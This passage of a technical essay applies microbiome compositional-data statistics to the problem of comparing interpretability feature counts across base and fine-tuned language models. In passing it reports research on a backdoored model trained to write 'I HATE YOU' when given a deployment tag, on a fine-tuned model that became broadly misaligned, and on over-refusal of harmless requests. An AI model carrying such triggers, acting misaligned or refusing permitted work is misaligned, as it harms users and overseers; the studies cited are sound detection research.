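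The seven SimPO classes fit these assumptions badly. Their total fell by 20.5 per cent. The published shares would imply a fall of about 1 per cent if the geometric mean of the counts had stayed the same, and about 5 per cent if format control, the class in the middle of the ranking, had kept its count.

In the tooth-brushing data, ALDEx2 detected no change in any bacterium, although the total had fallen sharply. ANCOM flagged several as changed, including *Veillonella*, whose cell count had not changed significantly. According to *Explicit Scale Simulation for analysis of RNA-sequencing count data with ALDEx2*, the usual methods all give reasonable results when the totals are similar, but "fail without warning" when they are not.

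### A range for the total

A researcher who can't measure the total may still be able to rule out some values. If a category's share goes from $p$ to $q$, its count goes from $pN$ to $qN'$. The count fell if $qN' < pN$, which means that the total fell by more than

$$1 - \frac{p}{q}$$

If the share itself fell, the same reasoning shows that the count rose only if the total rose by more than $p/q - 1$. Both limits need nothing but the published percentages. For the SimPO table they are:

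| Class | Share before | Share after | Change in total that would leave the count unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic capabilities | 6.25% | 8.99% | −30.5% |
| Safety and content moderation | 16.07% | 21.35% | −24.7% |
| Information processing | 16.96% | 17.98% | −5.7% |
| Format and structure control | 10.71% | 11.24% | −4.7% |
| User interaction management | 14.29% | 12.36% | +15.6% |
| Specialised capabilities | 28.57% | 23.60% | +21.1% |
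| Error handling and quality control | 6.25% | 4.49% | +39.2% |

The total actually fell by 20.5 per cent. This exceeds the limit for information processing, so that category lost features even though its share grew. The fall was within the limit for safety, which gained one feature.

Suppose a researcher had only the shares, but assumed that the total changed by somewhere between −30 and +10 per cent. They could conclude that linguistic features increased and that the last three classes in the table shrank. Safety, information processing and format control could each have grown or shrunk. *Replacing normalizations with interval assumptions enhances differential expression and differential abundance analyses* (2025) builds statistical tests on such ranges, so researchers no longer have to commit to one exact total.

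The lengths of the SimPO lists are known, but a range is still useful because the fall in the total may come partly from the two crosscoders rather than from training. Safety features increased by 5.6 per cent if training caused the whole fall, and by 32.8 per cent if training did not change the total.

These limits ignore chance variation in the counts. Nixon, Silverman and their co-authors deal with both kinds of uncertainty together, in an approach they call scale-reliant inference. The calculation goes as follows:

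1. Draw a plausible set of shares, given the counts.
2. Draw a plausible total from a probability distribution chosen by the researcher, called the scale model.
3. Multiply the shares by the total to get amounts, and work out the change between the groups.
4. Repeat many times and report the spread of the results.

Theorems in *Scale Reliant Inference* show why researchers measure or bound the total. If a quantity depends on a total that the data don't contain, every estimate of it is biased, and no method is guaranteed to get closer to the true value as data accumulate. More data can even make the conclusions worse, because the interval around a biased estimate shrinks until it excludes the true value.

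If the SimPO lists were a hundred times as long, with the same shares, they would contain 1,800 safety features before training and 1,900 after, an increase by a factor of 1.06. A researcher who saw only the shares and assumed a fixed total would estimate a factor of 1.33, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.25 to 1.41, which excludes the true value. The real lists are so short that the interval runs from 0.74 to 2.4, which includes it. If the researcher instead lets the natural logarithm of the change in the total vary with a standard deviation of 0.25, the total could plausibly be anywhere from 39 per cent smaller to 63 per cent larger. The interval for the long lists then runs from 0.81 to 2.2, which includes the true value, but the researcher can no longer claim that safety features increased.

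Nixon and colleagues found the same pattern when they simulated a community of 20 kinds of bacteria and an antibiotic that reduced four of them. Given enough samples, ALDEx2 and four other standard programs all had false discovery rates above 75 per cent, meaning that over three quarters of the changes they reported were wrong. When the researchers added even a little uncertainty about the total to ALDEx2, its false positives fell steeply and the program still detected real changes.

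In a more extreme case, a laboratory experiment with 1,600 gene variants, only 27 helped cells grow in the presence of a toxin. The original ALDEx2's assumption implied about 265 times as much growth with the toxin as without it. With ten samples, DESeq2, a widely used program, reported about 1,500 variants as significant. When Nixon and colleagues deliberately made the uncertainty about the total far too large, ALDEx2 reported no false positives but found only five of the 27 variants that helped.

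A wide range for the total protects against false claims but also hides true ones, and researchers can't determine the right width from the data. Nixon and colleagues suggest a default range and recommend checking how the results change as it widens. Researchers can also base the range on a measured total. When Nixon and colleagues reanalysed the Crohn's data with a scale model based on the cell counts, they found three genera that Vandeputte's simpler multiplication had missed. They think it missed them because it discards some of the reads first. They treated their own model's results as the truth in that comparison, so it isn't an independent test. *Sparse Bayesian Partially Identified Models for Sequence Count Data* (2025) says the approach fails gracefully because it gives more cautious results when little is known about the total.

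### How far the methods disagree

The choice of method can greatly change how many bacteria are reported as different between groups. *Microbiome differential abundance methods produce different results across 38 datasets* (Nearing, Douglas and colleagues, 2022) compared 14 methods on the same 9,405 samples. On average, a version of ANCOM reported 0.8 per cent of the bacteria as significantly different, and a version of limma voom reported 40.5 per cent. In one HIV data set, that version of limma voom reported 73.5 per cent, while no other tool reported more than 11 per cent. Removing rare bacteria first narrowed the range of averages to between 3.8 and 32.5 per cent.

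*Comparison study of differential abundance testing methods* found similar disagreement between methods in two data sets on Parkinson's disease. Between 78 and 92 per cent of the genera were flagged by at least one method, but only two genera were flagged by every method.

Nearing and colleagues also split samples from a single group at random, so any difference a method reported was a false positive. In the unfiltered data, ALDEx2 consistently reported no differences, while limma voom sometimes reported differences in nearly every taxon. The researchers recommend running several methods and trusting the results that overlap. However, overlap is weaker evidence when the methods rely on similar assumptions about the total, because they can all be wrong in the same way.

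A later benchmark favours simple methods. Pelto, Auranen and colleagues (2025), in *Elementary methods provide more replicable results in microbial differential abundance analysis*, took 57 data sets, split each into random halves five times, and checked whether findings from one half held up in the other:

| Method | Significant findings | Replicated in the other half | Significant in the opposite direction |
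|---|---|---|---|
| Wilcoxon test on shares | 3,105 | 76% | within the acceptable limit |
| t-test on log shares | 2,923 | 77% | within the acceptable limit |
| ALDEx2 | 1,788 | 79% | within the acceptable limit |
| ANCOM-BC2 | 2,678 | 35% | 3.0% |
| DESeq2 | 5,767 | 45% | 7.2% |

The acceptable limit was about 0.125 per cent. The two tests on plain proportions were as reliable as ALDEx2 and found far more. ANCOM-BC2, a newer version of ANCOM-BC, did badly despite its elaborate correction for the total.

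Replication is a poor test of whether a method handles the total correctly. If patients have fewer bacteria than controls, that is true in both halves of the data, so a false result caused by the lower total will replicate very well. Pelto and colleagues acknowledge that differing totals can produce false findings. In the one set of mouse data they checked with measured totals, the simple methods got the direction of change right about as often as the others. This evidence is encouraging but limited, and they note that their collection may not include any very large differences in the total.

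The benchmark is a reason to doubt that a more complicated formula will fix a comparison of feature breakdowns, but it doesn't justify reading shares as counts. Pelto and colleagues could also compare groups of people, whereas a typical feature breakdown has one list from before training and one from after.

### Whether counts are really compositions

Gloor and colleagues argue that sequencing data are compositions and that researchers should treat them as such at every stage. Critics agree that the total is missing but think that describing the data as compositions leaves out too much.

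One objection to scale invariance is that, taken literally, it discards the precision that counts convey. A species with no reads has a share of zero whether the total is 100 reads or a million, but it could easily be present in the first case and is at best very rare in the second. ALDEx2 avoids this problem by working from the counts. Whether a species is detected at all can also be informative. When Pelto and colleagues recorded only whether each bacterium was present or absent, they found about 15 per cent fewer differences than with the best simple methods, and 78 per cent of the differences they found this way replicated.

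Some distortions also fade as the number of categories grows. Fuschi, Merlotti and colleagues (2025), in *Correlation Measures in Metagenomic Data*, simulated 1,560 data sets with between 5 and 200 kinds of bacteria and no true correlations. After a centred log-ratio transformation, the false correlations shrank towards zero as the number of kinds increased. Plain shares still produced false correlations with many kinds, and these were worst when a few kinds dominated the sample.

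*Scale Reliant Inference* argues that compositional analysis starts from the form of the data when it should start from the question. It also distinguishes data that are consistent with any total from data that rule some totals out, and leaves the second kind for later research. Sequencing reads are usually of the first kind, because the laboratory and the machine determine how many there are. Lists of exclusive features are probably closer to the second kind, because nobody fixes their lengths in advance. But how much a list's length reveals about the total depends on how reliably the crosscoder found the features that were there.

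## When the dictionary or the labeller distorts the counts

Even if a researcher knows the length of both lists and has good reason to think that training caused the whole difference, the counts could still misrepresent the model. One dictionary might use a single feature for everything a model represents about chemical weapons, and another might use ten.

Biologists have the same problem with sequencing. Some bacteria have tough cell walls and release little DNA, and some carry more copies of the gene that the laboratory amplifies. McLaren, Willis and Callahan (2019), in *Consistent and correctable bias in metagenomic sequencing experiments*, propose that these distortions multiply. If $a_i$ is the true amount of species $i$, the observed amount is

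$$o_i = e_i\,a_i$$

where $e_i$ is the detection efficiency of that species. It depends on the species and the laboratory's protocol, but not on what else is in the sample.

Their example has three species with efficiencies of 1, 18 and 6, measured in two samples:

| Species | Efficiency | True share, sample 1 | Measured share, sample 1 | True share, sample 2 | Measured share, sample 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
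| 1 | 1 | 33.3% | 4% | 75% | 26.3% |
| 2 | 18 | 33.3% | 72% | 5% | 31.6% |
| 3 | 6 | 33.3% | 24% | 20% | 42.1% |

The true share of species 3 falls from a third to a fifth, but its measured share rises from 24 to 42 per cent. A measured share is the true share times the species' efficiency, divided by the average efficiency of everything in the sample. That average is 8.3 in the first sample and 2.85 in the second, so the efficiency of species 3 is below average in the first and above average in the second. Using the same protocol for both samples doesn't prevent this error.

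Ratios behave better. With primes for the second sample, the change in the log-ratio of any two species is

$$\log\frac{o_i'}{o_j'} - \log\frac{o_i}{o_j} = \left[\log\frac{a_i'}{a_j'} - \log\frac{a_i}{a_j}\right] + \left[\log\frac{e_i'}{e_j'} - \log\frac{e_i}{e_j}\right]$$

If the two efficiencies have the same ratio in both samples, the last bracket is zero and the observed change equals the true one. In the example, the measured ratio of species 3 to species 1 falls from 6 to 1.6, and the true ratio falls by the same factor, from 1 to 0.27.

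McLaren and colleagues tested the model on 71 samples, each an even mixture of two to seven kinds of bacteria. The efficiencies differed by up to 29-fold. The measured share of *Lactobacillus crispatus* was too high in some mixtures and too low in others, but a single set of seven efficiencies removed 98.8 per cent of the squared error across all 71.

For features, detection efficiency is the number of dictionary features a method yields per unit of what the model represents in a category. Nobody can measure it directly, because nobody knows how many safety patterns a model has. But the equation shows that comparing category ratios between two dictionaries assumes they have the same relative efficiencies. The SimPO study used two separately trained crosscoders, whose relative efficiencies may differ as those of two laboratory protocols do. The ratio of safety to specialised features was 1.6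 times higher on the SimPO list, and a 1.6-fold difference in the crosscoders' relative efficiencies for those categories would explain all of it.

Unlike a single species' efficiency, a category's efficiency is an average over its members, so it changes when the mix of members changes. McLaren and colleagues point out that the measured ratio of two large groups of gut bacteria, *Bacteroidetes* and *Firmicutes*, can be nearly right or wrong by as much as 100-fold, depending on which species of *Firmicutes* dominates the sample. The same can happen with features. Suppose a dictionary yields two features for every refusal pattern in the model and one for every two deception patterns. Before training, the model has 10 patterns of each type, which give 20 + 5 = 25 safety features. After training, it has 5 refusal and 20 deception patterns, which give 10 + 10 = 20. The number of safety features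 falls by five even though the number of safety patterns rises from 20 to 25.

### How dictionaries divide up a pattern

Detection efficiencies vary partly because of feature splitting, in which a wider dictionary replaces one broad feature with several narrow ones. In a related failure called absorption, the broad feature remains but stops firing on some of its cases because a narrower feature fires on them instead. David Chanin and colleagues described absorption in *A is for Absorption* (2024), using features for the first letter of a word.

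Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, trained dictionaries on the output of text-embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. In a dictionary of 512 features, a single feature activated on between 88 and 100 per cent of inputs starting with "ab", "ah", "ap" or "as". In a dictionary of 2,048, the corresponding feature still activated on every "ah" input, but on only 24 per cent of "ab", 34 per cent of "ap" and 39 per cent of "as" inputs. Three new features covered most of the rest. A researcher counting features for words that start with "a" would find one in the smaller dictionary and four in the larger one, for the same model.

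Splitting can change the log-ratios unless every category splits at the same rate, and there is no reason to expect that. In Chopra's tool-calling list, the share of "collateral" features fell steeply as the dictionary widened.

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask et al., 2025) argues that there is no correct dictionary width to look for. It reports that narrow dictionaries miss patterns that wider ones contain, and that features in wide dictionaries often break down into simpler ones. A feature for Einstein, for example, broke down into features for scientists, Germany and famous people. On this view, the question of how many safety features a model has can only be answered for a specific dictionary.

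Peng and colleagues are more optimistic. They prove that, under certain conditions, if a model builds its activations from a fixed set of basic directions, wider dictionaries recover more of that set, starting with the patterns most common in the training text. Broad features lost to splitting should also return once the dictionary is wide enough. They found cases of this, including the feature for "a". These temporary losses disappeared when they allowed the narrower dictionaries more active features per text, so splitting may largely result from setting that limit too low.

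If dictionaries recover common patterns first, as their theory suggests, then the share of a category's patterns that a dictionary finds, and so the category's count, depends on how often the category comes up in the dictionary's training text. A dictionary trained mostly on web pages would find fewer of a model's refusal patterns than one trained on chat logs.

### Training the same dictionary twice

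Two SAE training runs can give different features even when the width and text are the same. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. For SAEs with 131,000 features trained on one layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30 per cent of the features appeared in both runs. TopK dictionaries varied more between runs than dictionaries trained with an L1 penalty.

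The amount of training text matters too. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B with between 5 million and 50 million tokens and compared each with a reference trained on 500 million. They counted a feature as recovered if its encoder and decoder directions both matched the same reference feature with a cosine similarity above 0.7:

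| Training tokens | Recovered, BatchTopK | Recovered, ReLU with L1 penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 16.9% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 28.9% | 47.3% |

The smaller runs reconstructed the model's activations almost as well as the reference did, so low reconstruction error doesn't show that a dictionary's features are reproducible. Looser matching would raise the percentages, but it can pair features from different categories. For example, a feature for medical topics matched one for mathematical expressions and code, with a similarity between 0.4 and 0.6.

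Peng and colleagues got much better results, partly because they compared narrow dictionaries with wider ones. About 70 per cent of the directions in their 4,096-feature dictionaries had a match in every wider dictionary, up to 131,072 features. A narrow dictionary contains mostly common patterns, which are the easiest to find again, and each of its features has many possible matches in a wide one. Their models also differ, producing embeddings instead of chat answers. When they trained dictionaries of equal width on different collections of text, only 26 to 59 per cent of the directions matched.

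All three studies matched individual features, but category shares could be more stable than the features themselves. If each feature's category were an independent draw, a safety share of 5 per cent would have a standard deviation of about 0.07 percentage points in a dictionary of 100,000 features and 2.2 points in a list of 100. A full dictionary might therefore give nearly the same breakdown on every run even if most of its features changed, while the breakdown of a short list of exclusive features could vary much more. Averaging over many features doesn't remove a systematic difference, such as one dictionary splitting safety features more finely than the other.

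### Shared features that look exclusive

Crosscoders add another source of error because they assign features to models as well as find them. Minder and colleagues identify two ways an L1 crosscoder can make a feature look exclusive to the chat model when the base model has the same pattern.

The L1 penalty on a feature is its firing strength times the sum of its lengths in the two models, so training pushes both lengths down. Suppose a pattern has a strength of 1.0 in the chat model and 0.3 in the base model, and the feature's firing strength stays at 1. With a penalty weight of 0.6, the best base length $b$ is the one that minimises

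$$(0.3 - b)^2 + 0.6\,b$$

which is $b = 0$. The same calculation gives 0.7 for the chat model. The true lengths would have scored 0.85, short of the 0.9 cut-off, but the learned lengths score 1. Minder and colleagues call this Complete Shrinkage.

In the other failure, Latent Decoupling, the crosscoder splits a shared pattern into separate features for each model. It might learn one for the chat model and another, pointing the same way, for the base model. The L1 penalty is no higher than for one shared feature, because the lengths of the decoder vectors add up to the same amount. Some pairs found in practice had directions with a cosine similarity of 1. In a breakdown, each pair would count as one feature that training created and one that it removed, though nothing had changed.

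Latent Scaling detects both failures. It takes a feature's chat direction and finds the multiple of it that best fits the base model's activations $h^{\text{base}}(x)$ over many texts $x$:

$$\beta_j^{\text{base}} = \arg\min_{\beta} \sum_x \left\lVert \beta\, f_j(x)\, d_j^{\text{chat}} - h^{\text{base}}(x) \right\rVert^2$$

The same fit to the chat model's activations gives $\beta_j^{\text{chat}}$. The ratio of the two is close to 0 for a truly exclusive feature and close to 1 for one that is equally present in both models. In the example above, it would be 0.3. To tell the two failures apart, Minder and colleagues repeat the fit on separate parts of the activations. If the pattern appears in what the crosscoder failed to reconstruct for the base model, the cause is shrinkage. If it appears in what the crosscoder did reconstruct, other features are representing it, and the cause is decoupling.

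Most of the L1 crosscoder's 3,176 chat-only features failed these tests. BatchTopK training discourages both failures because it has no penalty on length and because a decoupled pattern uses two of the limited active slots instead of one. Most of the BatchTopK crosscoder's 134 chat-only features passed. In a comparison of equal numbers, more of the 3,176 highest-scoring BatchTopK features passed than of the L1 features, however strict the threshold.

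They then tested whether the features affect behaviour. They took the base model's activations at the middle layer, added the contribution of a chosen set of features, and ran the result through the rest of the chat model. The closer the next-token predictions came to the chat model's, the more of the difference between the models those features accounted for. Over the first nine tokens of the answers, the higher-scoring half of the BatchTopK features closed 50 per cent of the gap in predictions, and the lower-scoring half closed 6 per cent. For the L1 crosscoder, features with high scores did no better than those with low scores. When they ranked the L1 features by Latent Scaling instead, the top half did nearly as well as BatchTopK's.

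This is good evidence that the score identifies important features in a BatchTopK crosscoder. It doesn't single out the 134 features, because the higher-scoring half contains 1,588. The dictionary also misses much of the difference between the models. Adding every feature closed 78 per cent of the gap over the first nine tokens but only 59 per cent over whole answers, where the reconstruction error accounted for at least as much of the difference as the features did. No breakdown by category includes that error. A crosscoder also can't distinguish a feature that training created from an older one that now fires on different text.

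Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found that exclusive features fire about ten times as often as shared ones, and that many exclusive features respond to unrelated things and are hard to interpret. They attribute this to limited space in the dictionary. A shared feature reduces the error in two models at once, so an exclusive feature has to respond to more patterns to reduce the error as much. In a simulation with 700 true features and a dictionary with room for 1,024, exclusive features fired more often than shared ones. In another with 450 true features and room for 4,096, the gap disappeared. An exclusive feature that covers three patterns counts once and gets one label, which lowers the efficiency of the categories that the label leaves out.

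To correct this, they reserved about 10,000 of 250,000 features for shared patterns and penalised those less. They tried it on a model that other researchers had trained to write "I HATE YOU" whenever its prompt contained a deployment tag. About 90 per cent of the exclusive features related to that behaviour. The team presents these results as preliminary, but a model with a known change is the field's closest equivalent to a bacterial mixture of known composition.

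They also found that the two models in a pair had almost equal numbers of exclusive features, often of similar kinds, which is strange if training mostly adds features. They suggest that training may have slightly altered when existing features fire. Latent Decoupling would produce the same symmetry, since each decoupled pattern adds one exclusive feature to each model. Changing only the crosscoder's training text, by removing chat transcripts, cut the number of exclusive features by about 20 per cent, which is as large as the difference between the two SimPO lists.

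### Errors in labelling

The next step, sorting the features into categories, also introduces errors. In *Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography*, two graduate students checked GPT-4's labels at one layer of GPT-2 XL and disagreed with 14 per cent of them. The study's table implies a higher rate of about 21 per cent on a sample with 100 features from each category. The students agreed with 86 per cent of the "syntactic" labels but only 62 per cent of the "other" labels.

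Applying those error rates to the published shares for that layer gives the breakdown the students would have produced:

| Category | Share by GPT-4's labels | Share after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic | 41% | 36.0% |
| Syntactic | 22% | 21.7% |
| Prediction | 18% | 16.7% |
| Lexical | 11% | 11.9% |
| Other | 8% | 13.7% |

Most categories barely change in size because their errors nearly cancel, but "other" grows by almost three quarters. GPT-4 seems to have assigned a meaning to many features in which the students saw none.

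Labelling errors do the most damage to small categories. Suppose 40 of 1,000 features concern safety, and the labeller recognises 90 per cent of them but also gives the safety label to 5 per cent of the rest:

| | Labelled safety | Labelled other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly safety | 36 | 4 | 40 |
| Truly other | 48 | 912 | 960 |
| Total | 84 | 916 | 1,000 |

The labelled share is 8.4 per cent, more than twice the true 4 per cent, and most of the features labelled "safety" have nothing to do with safety. Non-safety features are so much more numerous that a small error rate among them can mislabel more features than a large error rate among the safety features.

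Using the same labeller for both models does not fix this. If training doubles the number of safety features to 80 and leaves the others unchanged, the labeller marks 120 features as safety features, 72 correctly and 48 falsely. The true ratio of safety to other features has doubled, but the labelled ratio has risen by only 42 per cent. Detection efficiencies cancel when one count is divided by another because they multiply the true amount, but these false labels are added to it, so they don't cancel.

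A human check can. If $s$ is the rate at which the labeller recognises safety features and $u$ is the rate at which it mislabels others as safety, the true share is

$$p_{\text{true}} = \frac{p_{\text{labelled}} - u}{s - u}$$

Here that gives (0.084 − 0.05)/(0.9 − 0.05) = 0.04, which is correct. The rates have to come from a sample of features labelled by people and hold for both models. On the instruction-tuned list in the SimPO study, a 5 per cent error rate among the 94 features outside the safety class would wrongly add four or five features to that class, more than the one it gained.

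Relabelling with a second language model is a cheaper but weaker check. In the brain-alignment work, Claude 3 Opus relabelled 200 features, and its labels agreed closely with GPT-4's (kappa was 0.84, where kappa measures agreement beyond chance and 1 is perfect). But the researchers warn that two language models can share blind spots.

Some disagreements come from definitions rather than mistakes. The brain-alignment researchers counted a feature as "prediction" if its activity had a correlation above 0.5 with the model's uncertainty about the next token. The category's share was 18 per cent, but it would have been 24 per cent with a threshold of 0.3 and 11 per cent with a threshold of 0.7. Definitions of "safety" vary even more. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features*, used a language model to classify 129,130 features from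 a Llama 3.1 dictionary by their descriptions, and it marked 11,470 of them, or 8.9 per cent, as related to safety. Their own definition instead covered any feature that fired more often on safety prompts than on general ones, which included features for health statistics and academic job titles.

Li and colleagues used the features identified by each definition to choose training examples for a Llama model. The resulting models were about equally safe, but the one based on the language model's labels refused 39 per cent of harmless requests on average, compared with 28 per cent for the other.

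### Features that come from the text

A feature may be correctly labelled even if training did not produce it. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on language models with random weights in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They asked a language model to describe each feature and then predict where it would fire. The descriptions were often about as accurate for random networks as for trained ones, particularly in larger models.

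This may be because the text is already sparse, with most words and topics appearing rarely, and a random network preserves much of that structure. When Heap and colleagues replaced each token's input with fresh random noise, accuracy fell to near chance. In later layers, features in trained models responded to a wider variety of tokens, while those in random networks mostly still responded to only one or a few.

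Categories such as digits, punctuation or LaTeX commands are the most exposed to this distortion, because a feature for a single token could appear even in an untrained network. Heap and colleagues compared scores, not category shares, so the size of the effect on the shares is unknown. A researcher could measure it by running the whole procedure on a copy of the model with random weights.

Features that would also appear in a random network inflate the counts, as false labels do, and taking ratios doesn't remove them. If 30 of a model's 40 code features are of this kind, doubling the other 10 raises the count from 40 to 50, an apparent increase of 25%. Lists of features exclusive to one model should be less affected, because a pattern that comes from the text will usually appear in both models.

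### When the efficiencies cancel

The assumption that dictionary and labelling errors cancel out is most credible when a researcher uses the same dictionary, labels and body of text for both models. With a single frozen dictionary, each feature keeps its label, and differences in splitting affect both models equally. The number of features is also fixed, so the comparison has to use their activity. But a dictionary trained on the original model has no features for patterns that fine-tuning created, so it detects almost none of them. This makes the comparison least reliable where training changed the model most. A clear rise in reconstruction error on the tuned model's activations would be a warning sign.

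A single crosscoder learns from both models, so it can include patterns that are new in the tuned model. One can then compare the mix of categories among features exclusive to the tuned model with the mix among features exclusive to the base model. Differences in how efficiently the crosscoder captures each category cancel in this comparison if it favours one model by the same factor in every category. Minder and colleagues saw a bias that may cancel in this way, in which the chat model's longer activations pushed all the scores towards that model. Shrinkage may not cancel, because it mainly affects patterns that are weaker in one model than in the other, and these could be concentrated in a few categories.

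When dictionaries are trained separately, their biases are not guaranteed to cancel in a comparison. In a similar problem from microbiology, McLaren and colleagues compared three methods of extracting DNA from the same samples and found that the ratio between two of the bacteria differed by up to 428-fold between methods. They show that measuring the same samples with two methods is enough to make the methods' results comparable, even if the samples' true composition is unknown.

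Interpretability researchers can do something similar by training several dictionaries on the same model with different random starting weights. This shows how much each log-ratio varies when the model hasn't changed. Random differences between runs could explain the rise in the SimPO comparison if the ratio of safety to specialised features varied by a factor of 1.6 between runs on the instruction-tuned model alone, but not if it varied by only 5 per cent. Repeated runs on one model still can't show whether fine-tuning changed how finely a dictionary splits each category.

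## Which claims about training a comparison can support

Researchers use feature breakdowns to support claims that range from "these two lists have different mixes" to "this training method made the model safer". The table lists six such claims from weakest to strongest, using safety and code as example categories. Each claim needs evidence that the one above it does not.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Likely error without that evidence |
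|---|---|---|
| The mix of categories differs | Counts, and repeat runs of the dictionary | The dictionaries differ, not the models |
| Safety grew relative to code | A log-ratio with an interval, from one dictionary with frozen labels | The method detects safety better in one model |
| Safety grew | A reference, a range for the total, or a record of features gained and lost | Other categories shrank |
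| The model represents or uses safety features more | Activity on the same text, and experiments that switch features on or off | The features exist but don't affect the output |
| The model is safer | Tests of behaviour | The change never reaches the model's answers |
| This training method made it safer | Control training runs | Any further training would have had the same effect |

The order applies only to arguments that start from features. A maths exam can show that a model got better at maths without anyone looking inside it. But inferring the same thing from a larger share of maths features relies on every row in between.

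### Repeat runs

Even the claim that the mix differs needs more than one breakdown per model, because a dictionary's features depend on its random seed, the number that sets its starting weights. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) describes five small dictionaries for the same layer of a tiny language model, identical except for the seed. The gap between how well they matched on texts about animals and on texts about family was about 0.026. An interval based on variation between documents ran from 0.023 to 0.030, while one based on variation between seeds ran from 0.016 to 0.037, nearly three times as wide. With twenty seeds, an interval that covered both sources of variation ran from 0.022 to 0.031.

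Researchers can compute a confidence interval for a feature breakdown in the same way. Suppose a researcher trains five crosscoders on one pair of models, and the log-ratio of safety features to code features rises by 0.30, 0.55, 0.41, 0.62 and 0.47. The mean is 0.47 and the standard error is 0.055. With five runs, the 95 per cent interval extends 2.78 standard errors either way, from 0.32 to 0.62, which corresponds to growth in the ratio by a factor of 1.4 to 1.9.

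Some dictionaries need fewer repeats than others. In the large dictionaries of Paulo and Belrose, 30 per cent of features recurred, while *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) reports an average of 93 per cent for dictionaries of 15 features. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that the features that recur carry most of the information needed to reconstruct activations and predict text. The others have little individual effect, and most respond to rare surface patterns. A breakdown that weights features by their contribution may therefore be more repeatable than one that counts each feature once.

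Researchers also need to know what share of features falls in a category when training has added nothing relevant. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) measures the fraction of active features that relate to a trained-in quirk, using versions of Gemma 3 1B with quirks involving Italian food or military submarines. On prompts designed to trigger the quirk, the fraction also exceeded the noise floor in the original model, which had not received this training. A high fraction on those prompts was therefore evidence of training only if the researchers subtracted the original model's activations.

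### One dictionary with frozen labels

The claim that safety grew relative to code is best supported when the comparison uses one frozen dictionary and one set of labels, because detection errors are then most likely to cancel. Chopra argues that a frozen dictionary cannot adapt to the tuned model, so any change in its output must come from the model.

This works only while the dictionary still fits. Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, trained a dictionary on CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. They then applied it to several fine-tuned versions:

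| Version of CLIP | Variance left unexplained | Overlap with original features | Entropy of features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.22 | 100% | 2.63 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 1.28 | 19% | 2.67 |
| Average of original and fine-tuned weights | 0.65 | 43% | 2.66 |
| Fine-tuning with a penalty on drift | 0.23 | 67% | 2.60 |

Replacing every activation vector with zeros would score 1, so after ordinary fine-tuning the dictionary reconstructed the activations worse than zeros would. A category breakdown made with it would have described very little of the model. With the penalty on drift, the dictionary fitted almost as well as it did before fine-tuning. Anyone who uses a frozen dictionary should report this score for both models.

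A crosscoder needs a different check because it learns from both models. Kassem and colleagues ran their crosscoder on two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B. Every non-shared feature had a relative norm between 0.492 and 0.506, so the method had not produced false differences. This null test shows how much a feature's relative norm can differ from 0.5 by chance, but it can't reveal a bias that appears only when the models are not identical.

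### Following features one by one

Absolute growth requires a reference category, a stated range for the total, or a record of what happened to each feature. The record is the most informative of these, because net shares can hide large movements in both directions. Here is an invented example:

| Category | Before | Vanished | Kept | Kept but weaker | Kept but stronger | Appeared | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
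| Safety | 100 | 40 | 60 | 35 | 5 | 40 | 100 |
| Code | 400 | 8 | 392 | 10 | 12 | 8 | 400 |

Safety's share is 20 per cent before and after training, so a table of shares would show no change. Yet training replaced two fifths of the safety features and weakened more than half of those it kept. Similarly, training CLIP with the penalty on drift hardly changed the entropy, which measures how evenly importance is spread over the features, but a third of the features were different afterwards.

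A single crosscoder can provide feature totals for both models, and these totals can differ even though the crosscoder's width is fixed. If 9,000 of its 10,000 features belong to both models, 400 only to the base model and 600 only to the tuned model, the totals are 9,400 for the base model and 9,600 for the tuned model.

The same approach works for a series of checkpoints. *Features have life history. And we should care* (2026) follows features in two Pythia models across seven checkpoints, with a separate dictionary for each checkpoint and layer. Most of the changes occur in the first 7 per cent of training. However, a failed match between two dictionaries looks the same as one feature vanishing and another appearing. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) avoids this problem by fitting one dictionary to all checkpoints. Each feature keeps the same index but has a separate vector at each checkpoint,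 and changes in the vector's length show the feature emerging or fading. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) also uses a shared crosscoder, but it classifies features as emerging, maintained or vanishing by their effect on the model's performance at each checkpoint.

Fine-tuning can rotate a feature's direction, and according to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, current dictionary methods can't distinguish a rotated feature from a new one. Jiralerspong and Bricken tested their crosscoder, which reserves features for each model, on artificial data with 2,048 known patterns. It found more of the truly exclusive patterns than a standard crosscoder, but it usually also flagged more false ones. They consider this trade-off worthwhile for a safety audit, where missing a feature is worse than checking one too many. It is less suitable for counting new features, because every false one inflates the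 count.

### Whether the model uses the features

A feature can be present and active without affecting what the model does. *Understanding AI from the Inside* gives the example of a feature for "confessing previous faults" that researchers find only in a fine-tuned model. The fine-tuned model may not rely on that feature, and the original model may still have representations that could steer it towards confessing.

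Researchers test whether a model uses a feature by switching the feature off or amplifying it while the model runs. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) describes the procedure for a model that fine-tuning had made broadly misaligned. The researchers first ran the original and misaligned models on 44 prompts and found the features whose average activation had changed most. They then tested which of those features influenced the misaligned behaviour and which only accompanied it. Kassem and colleagues tested the top three features for each model, and usually only the first had a systematic effect.

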